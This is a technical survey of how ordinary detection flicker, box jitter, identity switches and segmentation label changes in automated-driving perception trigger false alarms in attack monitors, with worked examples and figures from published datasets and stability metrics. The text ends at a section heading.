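# Natural detection flicker and identity switches as a source of false alarms in driving perception

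## What attack monitors check and how ordinary video sets them off

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras and, in many designs, LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns each camera image or laser scan (a frame) into a list of cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and tracks them from frame to frame so that the vehicle can plan around them. An attacker can falsify that list. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues sort such attacks by whether they make a real object disappear, make a nonexistent object appear, or give an object the wrong class. In one published attack, a screen on the back of a car shows a pattern that makes the vehicle behind classify the car as a person, which could cause that vehicle to brake on a motorway.

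Some defences check only the results of perception, regardless of the attacker's method. These attack monitors are programs that watch the results over several frames and raise an alarm when they look manipulated. They rely on the regularity of physical objects, which do not suddenly vanish or turn from cars into people. But even when nobody is attacking the sensors or the scene, perception software still loses objects, changes their class and assigns them new identities, and each such event can set off a false alarm.

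### From a frame to an alarm

Most driving perception systems run a detector and then a tracker, and both must finish before the system must process the next frame. *TrackShield* (2026), a defence against attacks that slow perception down, gives the usual time limit as 33 to 100 milliseconds per frame, or roughly 10 to 30 frames a second.

The object detector processes one frame at a time and outputs a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object. It first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, then filters them with two thresholds. The confidence threshold removes boxes that score too low. The overlap threshold applies to intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). When two boxes exceed this threshold, the detector keeps only the higher-scoring one. *AdROD* (Wu,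 Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses common settings of 0.3 for confidence and 0.4 for overlap. With these settings, a distant cyclist who scores 0.31 in one frame and 0.29 in the next disappears from the output, even though the image has hardly changed.

The tracker links boxes across frames into tracks, each with its own identity number. *SimpleTrack* (Pang, Li and Wang, 2021) divides tracking into four steps, which are selecting which boxes to use, predicting where each known object should be, matching boxes to predictions, and deciding when a track begins or ends. The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and velocity from its earlier boxes and extrapolates from them. Many trackers then score each possible match by intersection over union. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) rejects any match that scores below 0.2.

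Small objects fail that limit more easily. Suppose jitter, a frame-to-frame error in the box's position, shifts a box 14 pixels sideways from its prediction. A car box 100 pixels wide would still have an overlap of 0.75 with the prediction, but the overlap for a pedestrian box 20 pixels wide would drop to 0.18, and the tracker would reject the match.

The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a number of frames so that an occasional missed detection does not erase a real object. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) calls this number the reserved age. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical limit in LiDAR tracking at fewer than five frames, while Zhang and colleagues keep lost tracks for 30. After the limit passes, the tracker treats the object as having left the scene and gives it a new identity if it returns.

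Most identity switches, at least in LiDAR tracking, happen because a track ends too early. Wang and colleagues examined 2,891 vehicle identity switches by CenterPoint, a widely used LiDAR detector and tracker, and traced 2,890 of them to this cause. The other came from confusing two vehicles. Pang and colleagues, using a different tracker, attribute 95% of vehicle switches and 91% of pedestrian switches to tracks ending too early.

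The attack monitor comes last in the chain. It receives boxes, classes and tracks from the earlier stages, and in many designs nothing else, so any errors in their output carry over into its input.

### Three kinds of check

A persistence check raises an alarm when a tracked object vanishes for no visible reason. Wu and colleagues use one to defend against adversarial patches, printed patterns that suppress detection. If an object disappears without first shrinking, as it would if it were driving away or passing behind something, their program extrapolates its position for three frames. If the object has not been detected again by then, the program treats the loss as an attack and switches on up to ten additional detectors. A false alarm therefore wastes computing time rather than causing a sudden stop. Flicker, when the detector briefly misses an object that is still in view, can cause such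 false alarms. When Wu and colleagues shortened the wait to one frame, almost every momentary miss set off the defence.

Detections can flicker even when the scene is not difficult. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues collected sets of video frames taken within about a third of a second of each other and had people confirm that the frames in each set looked alike. They then scored three detectors on the frame in each set where the detector did worst. Mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, fell by a median of 14 points. The experiment shows that near-identical images can produce different detections, but the detectors are old, the videos are not of driving, and a worst-frame score does not measure how often detectors flicker.

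A class-and-movement check compares what an object looks like with how it moves. PercepGuard, a monitor by Man and colleagues, feeds the position, height and width of each successive box into a recurrent neural network, which infers the object's class without seeing the image. The monitor raises an alarm if that class differs from the detector's, and it can decide from about five frames. A class flip sets off an alarm when, for example, the detector relabels a cyclist as a pedestrian while the boxes keep moving like a cyclist's. PercepGuard also raised false alarms when the detector was right, on about 5% of objects in clean driving video. Man and colleagues attribute these errors to objects of different classes that move alike in the image. Seen from a turning car, a person on the pavement can move across the view much as a crossing car does.

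A motion-prediction check tests whether each detected object is where earlier frames imply something should be. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents one designed to catch attackers who inject false laser returns to create a ghost car a few metres ahead. A neural network takes 20 past LiDAR frames and predicts which class will occupy each cell of a map seen from above. The check lays every detected box over that map and counts the cells inside it. A ghost car is missing from the earlier frames, so its box contains mostly background. Jitter produces a weaker version of the same pattern, because a misplaced or oversized box also takes in background cells. On clean data, the predicted cells filled over 80% of the area of vehicle boxes but only somewhere over 50% for pedestrians. The rule requires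 a majority, so pedestrians have much less margin. An identity switch disrupts the check more directly if the monitor takes an object's history from the tracker, because the new identity has no history.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

In a hypothetical example with no attack, a car waits at a junction with its camera running at 10 frames a second. A pedestrian jogs behind a parked van that the camera sees end-on, and the van hides them for six frames, or 0.6 seconds. The detector has a confidence threshold of 0.3. The tracker deletes a track at its fourth consecutive miss. The persistence check tolerates three missing frames, and the motion-prediction check gets each object's history from the tracker.

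| Frames | Pedestrian | Detector | Tracker | Attack monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | In full view | Person, score 0.9 | Identity 7 | No alarm |
| 9–10 | Partly behind the van | Person, 0.6 then 0.35 | Identity 7 | No alarm |
| 11–13 | Hidden | No box | Identity 7 unmatched; position extrapolated | No alarm yet |
| 14 | Hidden | No box | Identity 7 deleted | Persistence check fires |
| 15–16 | Hidden | No box | No track | Persistence alarm continues |
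| 17 | Emerging | Person, 0.7 | Identity 8 begins | Motion-prediction check fires |
| 18–21 | In full view | Person, 0.9 | Identity 8 | Class-and-movement check has five boxes by frame 21; no alarm |

Two of the three checks fire even though no component has malfunctioned. The detector correctly reported nothing in frames 11 to 16, because the camera had no view of the pedestrian. Strictly, this is occlusion rather than flicker, but a monitor that receives only boxes cannot distinguish between them, or between either one and a patch that suppresses the detection for six frames.

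The falling scores are realistic. Zhang and colleagues show a person whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1 over three frames as someone else blocks the view. Pang and colleagues give a similar hypothetical sequence of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 with a threshold of 0.5. The track ends in the fourth frame and the object gets a new identity in the fifth, even though the detector produced a box for it in every frame.

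Small design changes alter the result. A test for gradual shrinking, like the one Wu and colleagues use, might prevent the persistence alarm if the box narrowed clearly in frames 9 and 10, but a jogger disappears behind an edge in about two frames, which leaves little shrinkage to measure. A tracker that kept lost tracks for 30 frames would probably match the pedestrian to identity 7 again in frame 17, giving the motion-prediction check a history to use. The persistence check would still fire in frame 14, because keeping the track longer does not fill the gap in detections. If that check looked specifically for identity 7, the alarm would continue even after the pedestrian returned as identity 8. The class-and-movement check fires only if there is another error, such as the detector labelling the half-visible figure a cyclist from frame 17 onwards.

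### The driving datasets

Counting such events requires clean video in which people have marked each object's true position and identity. Four public datasets supply most of this video.

| Dataset | Sensor frames per second | Labelled frames per second | Amount of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 10 | 10 | 6 hours recorded, about 1.5 released |
| nuScenes | 12 (camera), 20 (LiDAR) | 2 | 5.5 hours |
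| BDD100K | 30 (camera only) | 5, in the tracking subset | About 1,100 hours, of which 22 in the tracking subset |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 10 | 10 | 6.4 hours |

KITTI is the oldest of these datasets. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe it in *Vision meets Robotics*. They recorded it around Karlsruhe on five days in autumn 2011, always in daylight, so it has no headlight glare. Tracking researchers commonly use only a small part of it, 21 sequences with about 8,000 frames, or 13 minutes at 10 frames a second.

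Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) picked the 1,000 scenes in the nuScenes dataset, each 20 seconds long, from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. They chose interesting scenes, with dense traffic, construction sites and jaywalkers, so an alarm rate measured on nuScenes probably overstates the rate on a quiet road. The scenes are labeled only twice a second, so a 0.3-second flicker can fall entirely between labels. However, in a preliminary analysis, Caesar and colleagues found that they could reliably interpolate the labels to 10 or 20 a second, which makes the frames in between usable.

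Objects often disappear and return in ordinary driving video, as when a pedestrian passes behind a van. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 dashcam videos of 40 seconds each, with about as many from night as from day. Yu, Chen and colleagues labelled most of these videos only at the tenth second, but they labelled the 2,000 videos in the tracking subset throughout. In that subset, they counted 49,418 occasions on which an object went fully out of sight and later came back. Over 22 hours of video, that is roughly 2,200 an hour, or 37 a minute, across all the objects in view.

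The Waymo Open Dataset has the densest labels over the longest stretch of LiDAR driving. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with 230,000 labelled LiDAR frames. The scenes total 6.4 hours. Some comparisons list 5.5 hours, which is consistent with counting the 1,000 training and validation scenes but not the 150 test scenes. The four datasets together contain about 34 hours of driving with continuous identities.

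### From a false-positive rate to alarms per hour

Papers on attack monitors usually report a false-positive rate, the share of clean checks that raise an alarm. A check is one occasion on which the monitor could raise an alarm. The rate has no time unit, and a driver or fleet operator needs one:

false alarms per hour = checks per hour × false-positive rate

A monitor that checks every frame at 10 frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it falsely flags 360 frames an hour, or one every ten seconds on average.

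The same 1% false-alarm rate produces more or fewer alarms depending on how often a monitor makes a decision. A labelled nuScenes frame contains 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles on average. A monitor that tests each of them separately in every frame, at 10 frames a second, makes 972,000 checks an hour and raises 9,720 false alarms. The BDD100K training and validation videos contain about 7,300 tracks per hour, so a monitor that makes one decision per track raises about 73 false alarms an hour, and one that makes a single decision per 20-second clip raises 1.8.

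The 360 alarming frames can come from fewer than 360 separate incidents, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and errors therefore come in runs. In the van example, one pedestrian kept the persistence check in alarm for three frames. If every incident lasted three frames, there would be 120 incidents an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If each lasted three seconds, there would be 12 an hour, or one every five minutes. The formula gives the correct average number of alarming frames in both cases, but unless the length of the runs is known, a per-frame rate gives only the maximum number of separate incidents.

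## Measuring flicker in object detectors on clean driving video

The number of false alarms depends partly on how often the detector loses objects that are still in view. Researchers have measured this on clean video for about a decade, usually to improve detectors rather than to predict alarms. Some count missed detections, which convert directly into events per hour. Others score how much the boxes move or change size. These scores help compare detectors but are much harder to convert into a number of alarms.

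### Pairwise consistency

In 2021, Tung, Goel and colleagues, in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, proposed a measure called pairwise consistency. It shows whether a detector finds the same objects in two images that look alike, such as neighbouring video frames:

consistency = (shared objects − lost objects − regained objects) / shared objects

Shared objects have a label in both frames. A shared object is lost if the detector finds it in the first frame but misses it in the second, and regained if the detector misses it in the first but finds it in the second. The labels must identify each object across frames, because otherwise we can't tell whether the detector found the same car twice or two different cars.

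Suppose the first frame contains objects A, B and C, and the second contains A, B and D. Only A and B are in both. If the detector finds both of them in the first frame but only A in the second, it has lost one object and regained none, so its consistency is (2 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 0.5.

A detector can score 100% while missing objects, as long as it misses the same ones in every frame. If two people are in view, a detector that finds only the person on the left in both frames has a consistency of 100%, while one that finds the left person in the first frame and the right person in the second has a consistency of 0%, even though both find half of the people in each frame. The formula also leaves out boxes that match no real object, so a car falsely detected for one frame does not change the score, but it could set off a monitor that checks for objects appearing suddenly.

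Tung and colleagues scored each video by averaging consistency over all pairs of neighbouring frames. They tested four detectors (Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD) on 11 videos from the MOT Challenge, a tracking benchmark, and kept only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% across detectors and videos. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which first propose regions of the image and then classify them, were more consistent than RetinaNet and SSD, which locate and classify objects in one pass.

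Two of the 11 videos, KITTI-13 and KITTI-17, come from the KITTI driving dataset. Tung and colleagues published the results for individual videos only as a chart, so the range covers all of them rather than driving alone. The four detectors are several generations old, so the range is best read as a historical reference point.

### From consistency to flickers per hour

Subtracting these scores from 100% gives an inconsistency of 2.9% to 16.8%. This is the share of object-frame pairs (one object in two neighbouring frames) in which the detector lost or regained the object. Ten objects in view at 10 frames a second produce 100 object-frame pairs a second, or 360,000 an hour.

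| | Most consistent result | Least consistent result |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 2.9% | 16.8% |
| Flickers per hour, all ten objects | about 10,400 | about 60,500 |
| Gaps in detection per hour | about 5,200 | about 30,200 |
| Average time between flickers for one object | 3.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Each gap normally produces two flickers, one when the object drops out and one when it returns, so there are half as many gaps as flickers. A monitor that reacts only to disappearances could therefore raise an alarm at most 5,200 to 30,200 times.

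These figures are an upper range for alarms in this scene, and the real number should be much lower. Most monitors tolerate short gaps. The persistence check by Wu and colleagues waits three frames, so it would ignore every gap of one or two frames. Small, distant objects flicker most, and a monitor that checks only objects near the vehicle's path would skip many of them. The detectors were also general-purpose models, run at a stricter confidence threshold than the 0.3 that Wu and colleagues call common.

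Other differences could raise the hourly count. It grows in proportion to the number of objects, and an average nuScenes frame has 27 labelled vehicles and pedestrians, which would give 28,000 to 163,000 flickers an hour. Some MOT Challenge videos run at 30 frames a second, so their neighbouring frames are more alike than they would be at 10 frames a second, where the same detector might be less consistent.

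Even the lower end is high compared with what some researchers assume in simulations. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) tests trackers by deleting runs of detections. It labels the deletion "mild" when a run has a 0.5% chance of starting in each frame, "moderate" at 1% and "severe" at 2%. Halving the inconsistency that Tung and colleagues measured implies that gaps start in about 1.5% to 8.4% of object-frame pairs. The comparison is rough because natural gaps may be shorter than the simulated ones, but a tracker or monitor that works at the "severe" setting could still encounter more frequent gaps on real video.

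### How the confidence threshold changes the count

How often an object's score crosses the confidence threshold depends on where the threshold lies relative to the object's usual scores. In a hypothetical example, a parked car stays in view for ten frames and scores 0.72, 0.68, 0.74, 0.55, 0.71, 0.66, 0.73, 0.69, 0.48 and 0.75.

| Confidence threshold | Frames in which the detector reports the car | Flickers |
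|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Flicker peaks when the threshold falls in the middle of the object's scores. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector never reports the car, so the output is consistent but useless. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes the flicker for this car, but it also lets through more low-scoring boxes that match no real object, and those can flicker too.

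The same confidence threshold can remove many more detections from one detector than from another. In *BTQS*, Rosasco, Volta and colleagues ran four detectors on about 1,800 surveillance videos with 13 million frames and measured the share of frames in which each detector reported at least one person. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, this share fell from 60% to 35% for RetinaNet but only from 74% to 67% for Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet's training pushes its scores towards low values, so many of its correct detections score below 0.75.

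This complicates the comparison by Tung and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.7 for every detector. Many real objects probably score close to that threshold with RetinaNet and well above it with Faster R-CNN, so part of the difference in consistency may come from how the two models scale their scores. Estimating alarms for a particular vehicle requires measuring flicker at the threshold that vehicle uses.

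### What a flicker check finds when nobody is attacking

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) built a flicker check to find detector errors. Their program gives each new box an identity and keeps it for as long as the box persists. The check fires if an object changes between present and absent more than once within a set time, for example by appearing, disappearing and appearing again.

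The check used a night-time street video, with SSD as the detector. Manual inspection of 50 randomly chosen triggers found wrong detector output in 48 (96%). All 50 contained an error if mistakes in assigning identities also count. With a sample of this size, the true share of triggers with detector errors could plausibly be from about 86% to 99%.

This is an excellent result for debugging a detector, but if the same rule were used to detect attacks, all 50 triggers would be false alarms because the errors were natural.

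Kang and colleagues did not report an hourly alarm rate for the check. Their three checks on this video, including the flicker check, found some errors at about the 94th percentile of confidence, so errors are not limited to boxes that barely pass the threshold. For flicker, they took the confidence from the boxes on either side of the gap. Lowering the threshold may not remove all flicker, because a detector can score an object highly in one frame and miss it completely in the next.

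### Measuring jitter

Pairwise consistency treats a detection as either present or absent. It therefore ignores jitter, which can also set off a monitor that compares positions.

Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, introduced an early measure of both flicker and jitter that sums three errors. One of them, the fragment error, is the number of times an object switches between detected and missed, divided by the number of frame-to-frame steps. An object in view for 11 frames and missed in one of the middle frames has two switches in ten steps, or an error of 0.2. Tung and colleagues count the same events, but Zhang and Wang average them by object instead of by pair of frames, so a car in view for one second counts as much as one in view for a minute.

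The other two errors measure jitter. For the centre position error, Zhang and Wang divide the distance between the predicted and true centres by the object's width or height, then calculate how much this value varies along the track. A box that is always a tenth of its width too far to the left therefore has no jitter. They treat the box's size and aspect ratio similarly.

They tested two detectors on cars in KITTI and on a set of pedestrian videos. They left out KITTI's pedestrians because there were too few labelled boxes to train a stable detector. Their results are curves that combine many confidence and overlap thresholds, so they do not give a flicker rate for KITTI at any particular setting.

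### The Stability Index

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, developed a measure for the three-dimensional boxes that automated vehicles use. Their Stability Index, or SI, compares two predictions of the same object half a second apart. It first removes the object's real motion by expressing each predicted box relative to the true one and placing both in a common reference box. Any remaining difference comes from the detector. The index then scores four properties from 0 to 1:

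- Confidence (SIc) is 1 minus the change in confidence score, after dividing that change by the detector's usual range of scores.
- Location (SIl) is the overlap between the two boxes if only their centres differ.
- Extent (SIe) is the overlap if only their sizes differ.
- Heading (SIh) is the overlap if only their directions differ, or 0 if they differ by 45 degrees or more.

The overlap is intersection over union, calculated by volume. The four scores combine as follows:

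SI = SIc × (SIl + SIe + SIh) / 3

Suppose the box around a 4-metre-long car shifts 20 centimetres lengthwise relative to the real car between the two frames, which gives a location score of 3.8 / 4.2 = 0.90. The box also becomes 5% longer, for an extent score of 0.95, and its heading stays the same, for a score of 1. The confidence falls by 0.1 for a detector whose scores usually span 0.9, so the confidence score is 0.89. The SI is 0.89 × (0.90 + 0.95 + 1) / 3, or about 0.85. For a pedestrian whose box is 80 centimetres deep, the same shift would reduce the location score to 0.60.

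Wang and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset's validation set, which has about 40,000 frames. Average SI ranged from 80.5% to 84.9% for vehicles, 62.0% to 74.7% for pedestrians and 66.1% to 76.5% for cyclists. The table shows seven of the detectors and gives their accuracy as mAPH, a standard score out of 100 that also accounts for heading errors.

| Detector | Vehicle accuracy | Vehicle SI | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian SI |
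|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 72.6 | 81.4 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| PointPillars | 72.8 | 80.8 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
| CenterPoint | 73.7 | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 75.9 | 83.7 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| VoxelNeXt | 77.8 | 84.8 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| DSVT | 78.8 | 84.9 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| TransFusion (LiDAR and camera) | 79.0 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 |

Pedestrians score lower than vehicles, mainly because of location and heading. Their heading scores ranged from 58 to 79, compared with 92 to 96 for vehicles. These lower scores matter for the motion-prediction check described earlier, which already has less margin for pedestrians than for cars. Stability also falls with distance.

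The average SI combines missed detections with jitter. If the detector misses an object in either of the two frames, the pair scores 0, while jitter gives a partial score. A detector could average 80 by missing the object in a fifth of the pairs and being perfectly stable on the rest, or by missing none and scoring 80 on every pair, so an SI of 80 does not mean that 20% of objects flicker. An object missed in both frames also scores 0, whereas pairwise consistency would score it as perfectly consistent. The published averages therefore cannot be converted into flickers per hour.

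Wang and colleagues announce nuScenes results at the start of their appendix, but they publish figures only for Waymo.

### Why accuracy cannot replace a stability measurement

Accuracy scores average over frames and ignore their order. Suppose two detectors each miss a car in 10 out of 100 frames. The first misses it in ten consecutive frames, which produces one gap and two flickers. The second misses it in ten separate frames, which produces ten gaps and 20 flickers. Both find the car 90% of the time, but a monitor that fires on every gap would raise ten times as many alarms with the second detector. A monitor that waits three frames before firing would fire on the single long gap and on none of the short ones.

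Experiments confirm that accuracy and stability do not always improve together. When Tung and colleagues applied a noise filter to their videos, Mask R-CNN's accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points while its consistency fell by 0.3. Zhang and Wang found only a low correlation between accuracy and their three stability errors across 256 measurements. When Wang and colleagues trained CenterPoint to give similar predictions across longer intervals, its vehicle SI rose from 85.4 to 86.0 while its accuracy fell from 75.6 to 74.5.

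However, accuracy and SI are more closely related than Wang and colleagues conclude. They report no evident correlation, but across the 11 detectors they tested, the correlation coefficient is about 0.83 for vehicles and about 0.90 for pedestrians, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They also see no clear link between SI and MOTA, a tracking score that combines missed objects, false detections and identity switches, but that correlation is about 0.95 across the ten detectors for which they give both scores. Some correlation is expected because a missed object gets an SI of zero, and more accurate detectors miss fewer objects.

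Accuracy is an unsafe substitute for measuring stability because some detectors are more accurate but less stable than others. TransFusion had the highest vehicle accuracy of the 11 detectors, but six others had a higher SI. Wang and colleagues suggest that its camera images help it find objects but are less useful for placing them precisely in three dimensions. CenterPoint was more accurate than SECOND and PointPillars on vehicles but less stable than either. It is reasonable to guess that a more accurate detector will be more stable, but a team that switches detectors still has to measure the new one's flicker.

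### Current detectors

The best recent evidence from driving video comes from *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that saves energy by skipping the detector on some frames and predicting the boxes with a Kalman filter instead. When the detector runs but misses an object the program was already following, the program can fill in the predicted box for up to two misses in a row, but only if the detector's last match for that object had a confidence of at least 0.5.

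They tested the program on 200 BDD100K dashcam clips at five frames a second, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. In 61% of the frames on which the detector YOLO26x ran, the program filled in at least one object that the detector had recently detected but no longer did. The figure was 56% for both YOLO11x and RF-DETR-Large.

These percentages count frames with at least one missing object, so they are not rates per object. If every frame contained ten objects that dropped out independently, 56% and 61% would mean the detector missed about 8% and 9% of objects. Those rates are close to the top of the 2021 range for gaps, but the two are not directly comparable, because some of the missing objects had probably passed behind something or were leaving the view, and a box can also go unmatched because the prediction was wrong.

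Many of the objects missing from the detections seem to have been there. Filling the gaps raised average precision from 0.577 to 0.617, on a scale from 0 to 1. This could not have happened if most of the filled-in boxes had matched no object.

Taherin and colleagues report that the program filled in missing objects in 96% of the frames in a clip of dense city traffic, but in only 4% of those in a clip of a nearly empty motorway. An alarm rate measured on one type of road could therefore be badly wrong for another.

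*Moving Like a Human* (2026) counts flicker directly, though for one person outside driving. It tests YOLOv8n on a 57-second video of someone walking through scrubland, filmed with a moving hand-held camera. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector switched between finding and missing the person 174 times in 1,697 frames. This is an inconsistency of about 10%, or three flickers a second. At that rate, one person would produce about 11,000 flickers an hour, slightly more than the lower estimate for all ten objects combined in the earlier example. The 88 gaps in detection lasted 0.18 seconds on average, but three lasted more than a second.

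Video models, which process several frames together, can reduce jitter. In *DetAny4D*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far the corners of each predicted 3D box strayed from the object's average box over a sequence. On this measure, where lower is better, their video model scored 0.70, and DetAny3D, the most stable of the single-frame detectors they tested, scored 0.99. Their data combine 12 datasets, including KITTI and nuScenes, but they give separate results only for three collections of indoor scenes. The scores do not measure how often either model missed an object.

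There is less evidence for open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names. *Contextual Self-paced Learning for Weakly Supervised Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (2025) reports that one such detector, Grounding DINO, gave inconsistent predictions over time when it processed video frame by frame, but gives no rate. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) measures stability when the prompt's wording changes but the image stays the same. In one example, the detector OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person for "human" and "person", but with scores of 0.087 and 0.199. At a threshold of 0.10, only "person" produced a detection. A vehicle would normally keep its prompts fixed, so this does not measure flicker, but it shows how close to the threshold a correct box's score can be.

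None of these measurements gives a flicker rate for a current detector on KITTI or nuScenes. On KITTI, anyone with a detector could calculate one from the existing labels. The dataset's 8,000 commonly used tracking frames would provide about 80,000 object-frame pairs if each frame contained ten objects, but they would come from only 21 stretches of driving. Kang and colleagues left their flicker check out of their nuScenes experiments because two labelled frames a second were too few, so a useful measurement there would first require interpolated labels.

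## Measuring label changes in image segmentation

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel in an image a class, such as road, pavement, car or person, instead of drawing boxes around objects. Automated vehicles often use it to work out where they can drive. Because every pixel always has a label, there are no missed boxes to count. Segmentation is unstable when labels change without reason, for example when part of a pavement is labelled as road for one frame.

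Comparing the same pixel in two frames overstates label flicker because the camera moves. A pixel that showed a kerb can show road a tenth of a second later, with both labels correct. Pfeuffer and Dietmayer (2019), in *Separable Convolutional LSTMs for Faster Video Segmentation*, made this comparison on videos from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, and reported that about 6.4% of pixels changed label. (Their printed formula adds up the frames without averaging, but a figure this small is plausible only as an average per pair of frames.) They assumed that motion adds about the same amount for every network, which is good enough for ranking networks but not for estimating false alarms.

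### Carrying labels into the next frame

A fairer comparison first moves the old labels to where the scene has moved:

1. Run the segmentation model on both frames.
2. Estimate the optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each pixel moved between the frames.
3. Shift the first frame's labels along the flow to get an expected label map for the second frame. Flow rarely comes out in whole pixels, so each position takes the label of the nearest pixel. Averaging two classes would be meaningless.
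4. Mask pixels that have become hidden. Estimate the flow backwards as well, and follow each pixel forward and back again. If it does not return close to its starting point, leave it out.
5. Compare the expected and actual labels of the remaining pixels, and count the disagreements.

Without step 4, pavement that a pedestrian has just stepped in front of would count as changing from pavement to person. *SolarRenderer* (2026) uses the same forward-and-backward check to measure flicker in generated video.

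A vehicle that measures depth and tracks its own movement can replace the flow with geometry. For a pixel at (u, v) with depth d, a camera with focal length f and image centre (a, b) gives the point's position as:

X = d(u − a)/f,  Y = d(v − b)/f,  Z = d

The software then expresses this point relative to the camera's new position and projects it back into the image. Suppose the car moves 1 metre straight ahead between frames, which is 36 km/h at 10 frames a second. A point 20 metres ahead that appeared 200 pixels right of centre moves to 200 × 20/19, or about 211 pixels. A point 100 metres ahead would move only to about 202. If the distance measured at the new position in the second frame is clearly shorter than the distance to the point, something is hiding the point and the software masks it. This method works only for things that stand still, whereas optical flow also follows moving cars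 and people.

### A consistency score that needs no human labels

Cityscapes contains 5,000 clips of 30 frames, but only one frame in each clip has human labels. Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, therefore developed a score that compares a model only with itself:

TC(t) = mIoU(actual labels at t, labels carried over from t − 1)

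mTC = [TC(2) + TC(3) + … + TC(T)] / (T − 1)

Here T is the number of frames. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the overlap measure for boxes, computed on the pixels of each class and averaged over all classes.

They tested five networks on three Cityscapes videos and on one sequence from CamVid, another road dataset.

| Network | mTC on the three Cityscapes videos | mTC on CamVid |
|---|---|---|
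| ERFNet | 66.2–67.5% | 88.0% |
| ICNet | 70.5–72.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepLab v3+ | 72.5–73.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet38-ASPP | 75.1–76.0% | 88.1% |
| HRNetv2 | 77.3–79.2% | 75.7% |

The networks' stability ranking differs between the two datasets. ERFNet is the least stable on Cityscapes but almost the most stable on CamVid. The samples are also very small. *Semantic Video Segmentation by Gated Recurrent Flow Propagation* (2016) lists Cityscapes videos of 600, 1,100 and 1,200 frames, which total less than three minutes at 17 frames a second. The CamVid sequence lasts under seven seconds.

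mTC gives a small class the same weight as a large one, so it can be 75% even when far fewer than 25% of pixels changed label. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 980 of road and 20 of a pole, and half of the pole's pixels are labeled road in the next frame. The pole scores 10/20 = 0.50 and the road scores 980/990 = 0.99, so the mTC is about 0.75, although only 1% of the pixels changed label.

Varghese and colleagues suggest running the score in the vehicle to detect when perception may be failing. It seems suited to that, since it rose and fell with accuracy on every sequence (correlations from 0.54 to 0.97), though for Cityscapes they used HRNetv2's output as the correct labels. If the score were used to detect attacks, however, it would also react to natural failures. In a four-frame Cityscapes example with no attack, the scores for single pairs of frames ranged from 0.39 to 0.77 across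 the five networks, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.6 would have gone off repeatedly.

### Later results on driving video

Newer networks are somewhat more stable, though not by as much as their accuracy might suggest. *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving* (Varghese, Roß and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that process one frame at a time. Their mTC ranged from 75.7% to 82.1% on Cityscapes and from 71.4% to 86.5% on BDD100K. Replacing the small version of one model, SegFormer, with the large version raised accuracy on Cityscapes from 72.8% to 80.6%, but mTC only from 75.7% to 76.1%. Letting the models also use the two previous frames raised every mTC score by 0.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

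Rebol and Knöbelreiter (2020), in *Frame-To-Frame Consistent Semantic Segmentation*, measured how often a network changes its label on pixels whose correct label stays the same in two neighbouring frames. They used a stronger model's output as the correct labels. On Cityscapes video, the small network ESPNet changed its label on 4.5% of these pixels. Adding a memory of earlier frames and penalising changes during training cut this to 1.3%. Stability alone is a poor goal, because it can come with more persistent errors. In one intermediate version, changes fell to 2.4%, but the share of pixels with a consistently wrong label rose from 3.8% to 5.4%.

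Video consistency is a stricter measure that covers more than two frames. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) defines it as the share of pixels whose predicted label never changes during a window, counting only pixels whose true label also stays the same. In *Time2General*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model on KITTI-360 and tested it on Cityscapes with eight-frame windows. It scored 88.9% on the original images, 80.4% with simulated fog and 41.3% with simulated frost. These figures are approximate because few Cityscapes frames have labels, but the large drop with frost suggests that a flicker rate measured in clear weather could be far too low for a frosted lens.

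### When errors in the flow look like flicker

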